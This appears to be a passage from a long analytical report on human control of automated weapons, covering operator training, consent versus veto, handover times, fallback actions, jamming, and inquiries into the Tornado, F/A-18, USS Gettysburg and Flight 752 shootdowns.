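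Every team then faced four 30-minute missions set in the Persian Gulf. The researchers measured how accurately and quickly teams dealt with aircraft, how they ranked threats, how they worked together and how heavy the workload felt. They also tracked the tactical action officer's eye movements. When the paper was written, 78 people had taken part, including five teams that used the display without the training. The researchers were still analysing the data, so the paper gives no results for the display and training combined.

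Even a clear improvement would have been hard to interpret, because the study had no group with training alone and so couldn't fully separate the effect of training from that of the display. Johnston and colleagues write that it was difficult to get observers to agree when they used the programme's index of air-defence performance. Morrison and colleagues used a modified form of that index to score defensive actions, so their result also deserves some caution.

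All of this took place in simulators, and neither report measured mistakes in real operations. The Navy also planned to use parts of the new display and the programme's testing methods in research on consoles that would need fewer people. If a better display allows the Navy to use smaller crews, those crews may miss mistakes that an extra person would have spotted.

### Learning how the machine fails

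Training can reduce mistakes by teaching operators when the machine is likely to be wrong. On the Vincennes, it would have helped to know that a transponder reading could come from wherever the device was still set to receive signals. An operator who understood this would have had a reason to check again. Telling crews only that "transponder codes can be unreliable" would be less useful, because they wouldn't know which reading to doubt.

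People may also need to experience a failure during training. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) asked 24 people to manage a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the software make wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could make mistakes. The first group later checked the software's advice more thoroughly, though often still not thoroughly enough. When the software gave a wrong diagnosis in the main test, the people who followed it tended to have checked the least.

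The experiment supports practising with failures, but its evidence on checking is stronger than its evidence on errors caught. It had too few participants for weapon designers to estimate how much such training would raise the catch rate. The participants also weren't under attack while they checked.

A later experiment suggests that the lesson may not carry over from one kind of failure to another. In *Experience of Automation Failures in Training*, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) trained 45 people on a similar task and tested them a week later. Some trained with reliable software, some with software that misdiagnosed faults, and some with software that failed to detect them. People in the last group were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis in the test. They had learned that the software could miss a fault, but not to doubt the faults it reported. By the same logic, an air-defence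 crew that has practised spotting missiles the software overlooked may still believe the software when it labels an airliner a missile.

Crews also need to practise rejecting the machine's advice under realistic pressure. An exercise that rewards only quick shots teaches them to shoot quickly, a problem that also arises in training for Patriot air-defence crews. Instructors should include some exercises in which the right decision is to hold fire, and some in which the software looks wrong but is right. Otherwise, crews may learn to reject whatever the software advises in training.

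Operators who are too suspicious of the machine stop correct attacks as well as wrong ones. Suppose training turns the hurried operator in the earlier invented example into the careful one, but only 10 of the machine's 1,000 proposals are wrong. The training prevents four wrong attacks but also stops about 79 more correct ones. The training would be worthwhile if a wrong attack did at least 20 times as much harm as stopping a correct one. Otherwise, instructors would need to teach operators to get better at telling good advice from bad.

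### Keeping the skill to disagree

Operators can reject a machine's advice with good reason only if they can do at least part of its task themselves. If the machine always labels aircraft for them, they get little practice in judging an aircraft from its speed, course and height.

Airline pilots have a similar problem with cockpit automation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. An air-defence operator might likewise remember which buttons to press but lose the ability to tell whether a label makes sense.

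Manual practice should therefore include judgement. An instructor could hide the software's label and ask the operator to identify an aircraft from the raw data, then reveal the label and ask for a decision. This would let the instructor compare the operator's skill with and without the software. If the operator does no better than chance without the software, it makes little sense to ask them to check it independently.

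The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) recommends looking for such problems before anyone builds the system. The project, led by researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, calls on armed forces to ask whether routine use of an AI system would erode human skills, and in which tasks. It also recommends continuous training in cross-checking the system's output.

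Practice can't keep every manual skill useful. A person can't calculate the paths of a hundred incoming missiles in a few seconds, however much they train. But crews can still practise deciding when to allow automatic fire and recognising when the machine has lost the data it needs.

### Why training wears off

Rare software mistakes are hard to learn from on the job. If the software mislabels one aircraft in 5,000 and a crew handles 50 a day, the crew will see a mislabeled aircraft once every 100 days on average, and may never find out that the label was wrong. Simulators can show crews many more mistakes, but only the kinds that instructors have thought of. An instructor preparing the crew of the Vincennes would have had to think of a device still picking up signals from the airfield after the airliner had left.

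Software updates can make training obsolete. If engineers correct a weakness in identifying airliners but introduce one in identifying helicopters, a crew trained on the old version will distrust the system in the wrong cases. The AutoPractices Project recommends adapting training whenever the system or its objectives change, and retesting the system after updates. It adds that a stable interface makes the system's behaviour easier to predict. Training crews to use systems that learn during use is even harder, because the systems' weaknesses may change between scheduled updates.

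Retraining every crew after each minor update would be impractical. Engineers could instead run the old and new versions on the same test cases and give instructors the cases where their answers differed. Crews would need to practise only if the new version made different kinds of mistakes. They would also need to know which version they were using.

Team members also leave. If each member of a six-person team has an independent 50% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that the whole team is still together at the end of it is one in 64. A fully qualified newcomer may still not know whose reports need checking. On the Vincennes, a change in the watch arrangements had moved the experienced air-defence officer next to the captain and left a less experienced one as coordinator. Fogarty found that the tactical information coordinator thought this officer was weak and began to take the lead,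 which gave the mistaken altitude reports more influence.

The AutoPractices recommendations include hands-on practice with ambiguous cases and outright failures, and drills on what to do after a malfunction, a cyber-attack or jamming. Under the recommendations, senior commanders and engineers would train as well as operators. Users would also report problems to developers, who could then change the system or the training.

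The recommendations come from surveys, interviews and workshops with 49 people from technical, military, legal and other fields. The project didn't measure whether following them reduces mistakes. According to the project, defence organisations already use many of these methods with other military systems, but it doesn't establish how many crews receive such training on AI, or how often.

Armed forces could learn more by giving crews unannounced tests months after training, using the software then in service. Each test would mix correct labels with several kinds of mistake. Instructors would record the wrong attacks that crews stopped, the correct attacks they rejected, and the simulated airliners they shot down after misreading correct data.

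## Can a weapon stop safely or hand over control in time?

A trained crew can stop a mistaken attack if the warning comes early enough, the radio link works and the crew isn't busy with something else. In combat, all three conditions can fail at once, so designers must also decide what the weapon does when it gets no response. Stopping an attack is easier than taking it over, because the operator needs only a good reason to doubt the attack to stop it, but has to understand the whole situation to choose another target or fly the weapon by hand.

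### If the operator does nothing

A weapon may wait for the operator's consent before attacking, or it may attack unless the operator vetoes it. Either kind can also have an automatic fallback, a preset action it takes when it crosses a limit or loses its communications link.

| Arrangement | If the operator is silent | Harm that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The weapon doesn't attack | A real missile gets through |
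| Veto | The weapon attacks | It hits an airliner or a timber lorry |
| Automatic fallback | Once it crosses a limit or loses its link, the weapon takes its preset action, such as flying home | The preset action is wrong for the situation |

A fallback doesn't depend on anyone paying attention, but it responds only to conditions the machine can detect, such as a boundary, a time limit or a lost signal. It wouldn't save the timber lorry if the drone was inside its permitted area, had a working link and had labelled the lorry with high confidence.

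Requiring consent and allowing a veto give the same result when the operator always answers in time. Suppose the careful operator in the earlier invented example, who catches 60% of wrong proposals and rejects 10% of correct ones, answers only 80% of the 1,000 proposals in time. If the weapon needs consent to attack, 32 wrong attacks go ahead and 252 correct ones are stopped. If it attacks unless the operator vetoes, 52 wrong attacks go ahead and 72 correct ones are stopped. Requiring consent prevents 20 more wrong attacks but also stops 180 more correct ones, so it reduces harm overall only if a wrong attack does more than nine times as much harm as stopping a correct one.

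That is plausible for a planned strike on a building but less so for a warship under missile attack, which may have as many crew as an airliner has passengers.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, reach a similar position from law and ethics. By default, they want a person to choose the targets. They would let a machine choose, subject to a person's approval, when commanders have already planned the attack on a known target, or in places without civilians, such as deserts and the high seas. They might accept a person having only the power to veto for systems that defend occupied sites and vehicles, such as Israel's Iron Dome. States would have to agree on each exception, and a weapon that loiters or learns would need closer control because it is harder to predict.

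Requiring an operator's consent before a strike protects bystanders if the operator doesn't respond, but not if the operator approves carelessly. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation's warning about an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes". The delegation argued that such a person controls the weapon but exercises little judgment.

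### Why people take over badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people struggle to take over from machines they have been watching. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where engineers automated whatever they could and left emergencies to the operators. This gave operators the hardest part of the job and little practice at it.

Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can keep effective watch for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

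An operator who must take over within seconds also lacks a sense of what has been going on. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. While running it, they remembered their own predictions and decisions, so they knew what to expect. An operator at the air-defence battery who has just looked up may see a fast object without remembering that a friendly jet is due back.

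Automation can also conceal a fault by correcting for its effects. If a drone's autopilot steers against a failing motor, the drone may seem to fly normally until the autopilot can't compensate any longer and hands the operator an aircraft that is almost out of control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

Her paper was an argument based on earlier research, and later experiments support much of it. Psychologists describe people who have lost track of an automated process as "out of the loop", even if they are still "on the loop" in the military sense. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier analysis of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload when it worked, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when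 it failed. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

The effect is less certain among professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) found no such loss among trained operators in a realistic nuclear-plant simulation. Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment couldn't show what happens when the automation itself fails, because a valve failed while the software helping the operators kept working. They are defending their own theory, but the objection is fair, and they accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

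### How long does it take to regain control?

Carmakers have a similar problem when a self-driving car reaches its limits and prompts the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles on the subject in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026). They define takeover time as the interval between the prompt and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one large analysis in their review, takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

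Drivers also vary widely in how long they take to resume control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), 26 people drove a simulator at 70 miles per hour in the experiment. Those busy with another task took longer to respond.

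A driver can turn the wheel before understanding what is happening. For *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated motorway scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the traffic from memory. Participants' knowledge of the other cars' positions stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgment of the cars' relative speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. An air-defence operator also needs to know where objects are and how fast they are moving.

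In another simulator experiment, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), some drivers did a task inside the car and were told not to look at the road. Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who got only four seconds' notice to take over.

Danger can also grow after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou studied 2,031 takeovers on real roads in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to a possible collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. The drivers did not necessarily do worse than the automation would have, since many may have stepped in because they saw danger developing, and brakes take time to work. But designers can't assume that the danger ends when a person takes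 control.

These numbers apply only loosely to weapons. A driver sees the road directly and can often reduce the danger by braking. The operator of a distant drone sees a screen, may have to judge whether a target is lawful, and may have no action that is safe for everyone. But soldiers train for the task, and pressing a stop button requires no steering. Liang and colleagues warn that even results from driving simulators can differ substantially from those in real cars.

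Liang and colleagues' advice on warning times is more useful to weapon designers than any particular number of seconds. They recommend adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time, because some drivers take much longer than average and a system that allows only the average time will fail many of them. In the studies they compared, the suggested warning times left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of about 2.65 seconds. Much earlier warnings can backfire, since drivers may treat them as false alarms.

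In tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars prompted their drivers to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, argue that such a sudden handover makes the person a scapegoat for faults in the design. An operator would be in the same position if a weapon battery prompted them to identify an object half a second before firing.

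### Two alerts at once

Suppose a drone selects a vehicle, alerts its operator 20 seconds before impact, and attacks unless the operator vetoes the strike. The operator has been watching several quiet screens. The times in this example are invented.

| Step | Time needed | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| The alert reaches the operator | 1 second | 1 second |
| The operator works out what is happening | 7 seconds | 8 seconds |
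| The operator decides | 6 seconds | 14 seconds |
| The veto reaches the drone | 1 second | 15 seconds |

The drone has five seconds left to turn away. That may be enough if it can still turn away so close to the target.

Suppose a second drone selects another vehicle at the same moment. The operator can't begin on the second alert until 14 seconds have passed, so the second veto arrives after 28 seconds, eight seconds too late. Even if the operator already understood the second situation and needed only the six seconds to decide, the veto would arrive after 21 seconds, still one second too late. If the drones instead needed the operator's consent to attack, the second one would not attack. At worst, the operator would miss a correct attack.

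Longer warnings help only up to a point. With 40 seconds' notice, the operator could deal with two simultaneous alerts but would respond to a third alert one second too late.

Researchers in robotics estimate how many machines a person can run at once with a measure called fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base it on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to give it new instructions. In its simplest form,

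fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

If a drone can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4 drones, a number called the fan-out. While the first drone works alone, the operator can attend to the other three, then return to the first just as it needs help.

This schedule assumes that the drones need help one at a time. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the usual model also leaves out false alarms. Olsen and Goodrich themselves note that each robot takes more effort to manage as the number of robots grows, partly because people must remember what each one is doing. If remembering adds 15 seconds to each interaction in the example, the fan-out falls from four to three.

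Fan-out also measures the wrong thing for a weapon whose operator can veto attacks, because it is based on average demand, and a mistaken attack may depend on the busiest few seconds. In the 20-second example, the operator needs at least eight seconds between alerts to deal with both. If four drones each send an alert every ten minutes on average, at random and independently, about 4% of alerts will be followed by one from another drone within eight seconds. In practice, the alerts would probably cluster. Four drones that reach the same convoy may all send alerts at once, and the operator may have time to veto only one attack.

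Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. Weapons testers should instead count the vetoes that arrive too late, because a crew may attack more correct targets with six drones than with four but also fail to stop more mistaken attacks in time.

### What should the weapon do after it stops?

A drone in flight needs more instruction than "stop." Ending the engagement, as the American directive may require, leaves the drone in the air, and each action it could then take protects some people and may endanger others.

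| Fallback | Whom it protects | Whom it may endanger |
|---|---|---|
| Break off | People at the target | Troops who needed the attack, and people wherever the weapon goes next |
| Return | People near the target | Friendly troops along the route and at the landing site |
| Loiter | People at the target, while the crew tries to restore the link | People below, if the weapon runs out of fuel or resumes an outdated attack |
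| Disarm | People near the place where it comes down, from an explosion | Anyone under a falling aircraft, or who handles a warhead that didn't disarm properly |
| Self-destruct | People who might later find a live weapon | Anyone within reach of the blast and wreckage |

Self-destruction may endanger nobody over open sea but do more harm than the original attack if it happens over a town. Returning to base is often attractive because it preserves the weapon, but it requires reliable navigation, and troops there may not be able to tell whether an approaching armed drone is still responding to commands.

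A weapon can take several actions in sequence. For example, a drone that loses its link might break off its attack, loiter briefly over empty ground, and then return if it can navigate. If it can't, it might disarm and come down in an area the commander chose before launch. The weapon should also need new permission before it resumes an attack, in case its target has moved.

Van Diggelen and colleagues call such a plan prior control. People have time to think when they set the rules in advance, but they know less about the conditions in which the weapon will apply them. A field that was empty in the morning may be full of refugees by the afternoon. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore want people to make as many decisions as possible beforehand and adjust them in real time, but people can't make those adjustments if the link is lost.

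Defensive weapons are harder to stop safely. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but some processes, such as flight, can't simply stop. Air defence under attack is similar, because a battery that holds its fire when its software fails or its operator stops responding leaves the people it protects exposed.

Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. A battery's designers can also limit what it may attack without an operator. It might keep firing at objects heading for the site much faster than any airliner flies, but hold fire at everything else. This would protect most airliners, but slower missiles would get through, and a fast friendly jet might still be at risk.

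Commanders should make this choice before the battle, together with the people responsible for civilian air traffic. Closing the airspace makes automatic fire less dangerous to airliners, but if they can't close it, they may have to accept more risk to the crew or keep a second operator at the console.

### When the enemy cuts the link

Enemies have the most reason to jam a weapon's radio link when the weapon is approaching its target, which is also when its operator is most likely to need to veto the attack. If the weapon attacks unless it receives a veto, jamming prevents the operator from stopping a mistaken attack. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, the weapon has then moved from human supervision to full autonomy, which they consider incompatible with meaningful human control.

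If a weapon needs human consent to attack, jamming prevents correct attacks as well as mistaken ones. This gives armed forces a strong reason to stop requiring consent. Van Diggelen and colleagues put poor or jammed communications first among the reasons militaries want autonomous systems, followed by the speed of events and the number of machines.

Designers can preserve the operator's veto by letting a weapon attack only while it keeps receiving a signal that the link works. The weapon breaks off when the signal stops, but this means an enemy could protect any target with a jammer. That may be acceptable for a drone searching for targets near a town, but it would be reckless for a ship's last defence against missiles. A stop control connected by cable is a better solution for the ship, because its operator is on board.

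Under the Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, operators must be able to intervene in time even if the weapon fails, and the department counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. A weapon that can be stopped only through an easily jammed radio would therefore seem not to qualify, although the directive has no separate rule for lost links. Whether a weapon qualifies affects oversight, because the exemption from senior review for supervised defensive weapons also covers networked weapons located away from the base they protect.

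Crews need to know when they can no longer stop an attack. A console that shows only that an operator has sent a stop command may reassure the crew while the weapon continues its attack. The console should show separately whether the weapon has received the command and whether it has stopped attacking. Until the console confirms that it has stopped, the crew should assume that the attack is continuing and warn anyone they can reach near the target.

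A stop command must also be hard to forge, or an enemy could switch off a city's defences during an attack. The Department of Defense requires protection against such interference. But each security check can delay a genuine command, and in the invented timeline the operator has only five seconds to spare. Testers should measure the total delay with the security checks running, interfere with the link at unpredictable moments, and include crews who have been watching screens for hours with nothing happening.

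## What do accidents with supervised air-defence weapons show?

In the best-documented air-defence accidents, crews fired at friendly or civilian aircraft because their information was wrong or incomplete and little prompted them to doubt it. Better training or clearer controls might have prevented some of these shots. But a better console would not have fixed other contributing causes, which included broken identification equipment, poor communication between units and a failure to close airspace.

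Air defence has the longest record of people supervising machines that classify and engage targets, because missiles arrive too fast for a crew to do everything by hand. The US Army fielded the Patriot air-defence system in January 1984. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work with such systems as an engineering psychologist. He describes a semi-automatic mode, which requires an operator's consent to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the operator can only veto firing.

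Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many aircraft fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for operators to handle each step. Hawley thinks this experience made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about the human side of automated air defence, but he couldn't persuade the people who developed the system and its training to be more cautious.

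### A Tornado returning to base

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to a base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit the second aircraft as it began its descent, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the accident.

The mistake began when the Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software recognised such missiles partly by their flight path, and its criteria covered the many types in use worldwide, although the crew faced only Iraq's. The screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery.

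The battery then sent the aircraft an encrypted identification request and got no reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery couldn't request the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes. Loading them might not have helped, since a complete power failure would presumably have prevented this reply too.

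The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had included little about false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew also knew little about other air traffic. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery.

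It isn't clear whether the crew consented to the launch or merely failed to veto it. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, but Hawley implies that the Patriots were in automatic mode.

Two of the inquiry's remedies are also human-centric design, but they would help the pilots of aircraft that might be shot down more than the Patriot crew. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with a control authority after each take-off. If the pilots had known about the fault, they could have followed the procedures for returning without IFF, though the inquiry found some of those instructions misleading.

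### An order to get ready

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before each shot. They left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no missile could be fired until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But they were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to search for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died while returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

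The standby setting meant that the system needed the director's consent to fire, but the order that gave this consent sounded like an order to prepare. The interface rules in the Pentagon's current directive are meant to prevent this kind of confusion. A warning such as "launchers will fire when ready" might have prevented it, provided the director could see the warning at headquarters.

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey cites both shootdowns as examples of errors that occur when operators have little time to veto an attack. Time pressure surely contributed, but it doesn't explain everything. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute and probably should have used more of it, while the director in the second case seems not to have realised that a veto was needed.

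### What the crews were up against

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defence, judged the Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Over 30 days, the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

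At that ratio, even a classifier that mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. A crew who knew only that the software was right about friendly aircraft 99.99% of the time would trust its alarms far too much.

The Defense Science Board found three main shortfalls. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) mode performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries, surveillance aircraft and ships did not share a reliable picture of the sky. Finally, the Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. Human-centric design could help most with this third shortfall. The board recommended more operator control, which would require changes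 to the software, displays and training.

Hawley is less confident that operators could use that control well. In an email about the shootdowns, a general asked how to stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that the Army can't expect this of people, for reasons much like Bainbridge's. He adds that the automatic mode had few points at which an operator could influence an engagement short of stopping it.

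The Army made matters worse after 1991 by staffing Patriot crews with less experienced soldiers and giving them less training. Its own inquiry later criticised "rote drills" that left little room for critical thinking. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the crew has a veto.

The Army has since added checks before firing and taught crews to question the software's labels. But by 2017 it had not made training substantially longer, and it still moved soldiers on before they became proficient. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the test script. These tests are better evidence of whether the changes worked than the absence of further shootdowns in the Iraq war, because after the second shootdown the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without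 its permission, even in self-defence, and they launched no more missiles in that war.

That restriction protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley thinks it effectively put the Patriots out of action, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask permission. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles, but missing even one can be deadly. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot's software let through a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia.

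*Machine Failing* (2024), which examines the 1991 and 2003 cases, traces such accidents to the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors settle the requirements long before soldiers try the product, and by then changing it is expensive. Hawley recalls that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, but the Army fielded it anyway. If this account is right, involving crews from the start of design could prevent more errors than training them to work around a finished product's flaws.

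### The Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the findings of the Navy's investigation, published a year later with many redactions.

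The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks, and its crew had repeatedly lost Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The crew on watch did not know the IFF wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and the radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems.

That evening the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had responded to American air strikes by launching drones and cruise missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship had labelled the two jets "unknown" rather than "friendly". The crew mistook the first for an anti-ship missile, and the captain decided to fire.

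The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days, and TWZ reports that it took no part in planning that day's strikes. The investigators still concluded that the captain had enough information to know the shot was wrong. They added that people at several levels could have prevented it.

On the Gettysburg, the fault was in equipment the crew was using, so a better display could plausibly have helped by showing whether an aircraft had not answered or the ship could not receive answers. The directive's rule on status feedback seems to cover this. In the Tornado's case, the fault was in the aircraft, so the battery's display could not have revealed it.

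The accident also shows that a stop control achieves little if nobody gives the order. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that people on the Gettysburg ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain, who could have ordered a halt, did not do so for almost five minutes after the first report. The ship fired its two missiles within about a minute of each other, so a prompt order might have come too late for the first jet but could have prevented the second launch.

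The Navy later found that the IFF problem also affected other ships. Officials told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system and had started 15 training initiatives. If mistakes become rarer, it will be hard to know which of these changes was the cause.

### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases used by American forces in Iraq, and it was expecting retaliation. It had placed mobile air-defence units near the airport but kept the airspace open.

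Iran's investigators attributed the shootdown to a chain of errors by the crew of one missile unit. The crew had failed to align the unit properly after moving it, so its direction readings were off by 105 degrees. According to OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752*, the investigators reported that the operator classified the airliner as a threat, couldn't reach the Coordination Centre, and violated procedure by firing without a reply. The airliner had done nothing unusual, and its transponder was working.

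A Canadian government team accepted that the operator had probably misidentified the aircraft, but not that this fully explained the shootdown. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* explains that the misalignment would have made departing airliners seem to come from the southwest. Four other flights took off between the time Iran says it moved the unit and the departure of Flight 752. The team thinks the operator very likely asked commanders about some of these flights, which should have exposed the error. Iran says the unit was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, but the team considers this questionable.

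The final report on Flight 752 by Iran's investigators, quoted in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity*, attributes the failure of the safety measures to "an unanticipated error in threat identifications". The error was foreseeable, because Iran had put anxious crews on high alert beside a busy international airport. Global Affairs Canada criticises the Iranian military for judging the risk of misidentification "low" and for not warning airlines around Tehran. The only precaution that applied to Flight 752 was military clearance before it started its engines. The Canadian team's chapter *Command and Control Failures* adds that one Iranian coordination centre had the flight's details, but that Iran has not shown whether anyone passed them to the missile unit.

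An automatic alignment check, or a lock that blocked launches without the Coordination Centre's approval, might have prevented the accident. But the lock would also have stopped the unit from firing at a real attacker whenever communications failed. Closing the airspace would have protected the airliner whatever the operator did.

### Which measures might have helped?

None of these inquiries tested how the same crew would have acted with different equipment or training, so the judgements in the table are inferences from the findings.

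| Case | Display | Training | Explanation | Stopping or handover | Causes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Possibly, if it had shown other units' data | Probably, with practice on false alarms | Possibly, by showing how broad the missile criteria were | Probably, if the crew had held fire a little longer | Failed IFF, missing codes and data links, firing rules, flight routing |
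| F/A-18, 2003 | Probably, by warning that "ready" meant "fire" | Probably, with practice in this combination of settings | Unlikely, unless it revealed the interference | Probably, if each launch had needed explicit consent | Radar interference, an improvised standby procedure |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Possibly, by showing that the IFF was faulty | Probably, with more time alongside the carrier group | Unlikely without better data | Possibly for the second launch, probably too late for the first | IFF and Link 16 faults, reduced radar coverage, poor planning |
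| Flight 752, 2020 | Possibly, with an alignment warning | Possibly, with drills on alignment and lost communications | Unlikely while the direction was wrong | Probably, with a lock on unapproved launches | Open airspace, weak command, failed communications |

Explanations look least useful because most of them would have drawn on the same bad data as the target label. Training looks more useful, but investigators who know what went wrong can nearly always find some training that would have helped.

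### What accident records leave out

Accidents can't show what share of a weapon's mistaken proposals to fire are caught by its crew, because there is usually no wreckage or inquiry when a crew correctly holds fire. Two wrong shots could mean that crews caught none of two mistaken proposals, or 98 of 100. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991, but these aren't enough to calculate a rate.

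The number of engagements is usually unknown too. Iraq in 2003 is a partial exception, where Patriots are known to have made 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft. That is 18%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. This rate is useful to someone deciding whether to trust an alarm. For a pilot deciding whether to fly, the more useful figure is the rate per sortie, which was about one loss in 20,000.

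Investigators' conclusions also depend on whom they work for and what they count as a cause. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed transponder. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of them concerning the Patriot and its crew's procedures. The two countries shared evidence, so they probably differed more in emphasis than on the facts.

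Inquiries may tend to blame individuals because it is easier to name the person who pressed a button than to trace a decision about software requirements made years earlier. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. *Machine Failing* notes that investigators often count software as having failed only if it didn't meet its specifications, so the crew is blamed when a confusing interface works as specified. However, US Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado.

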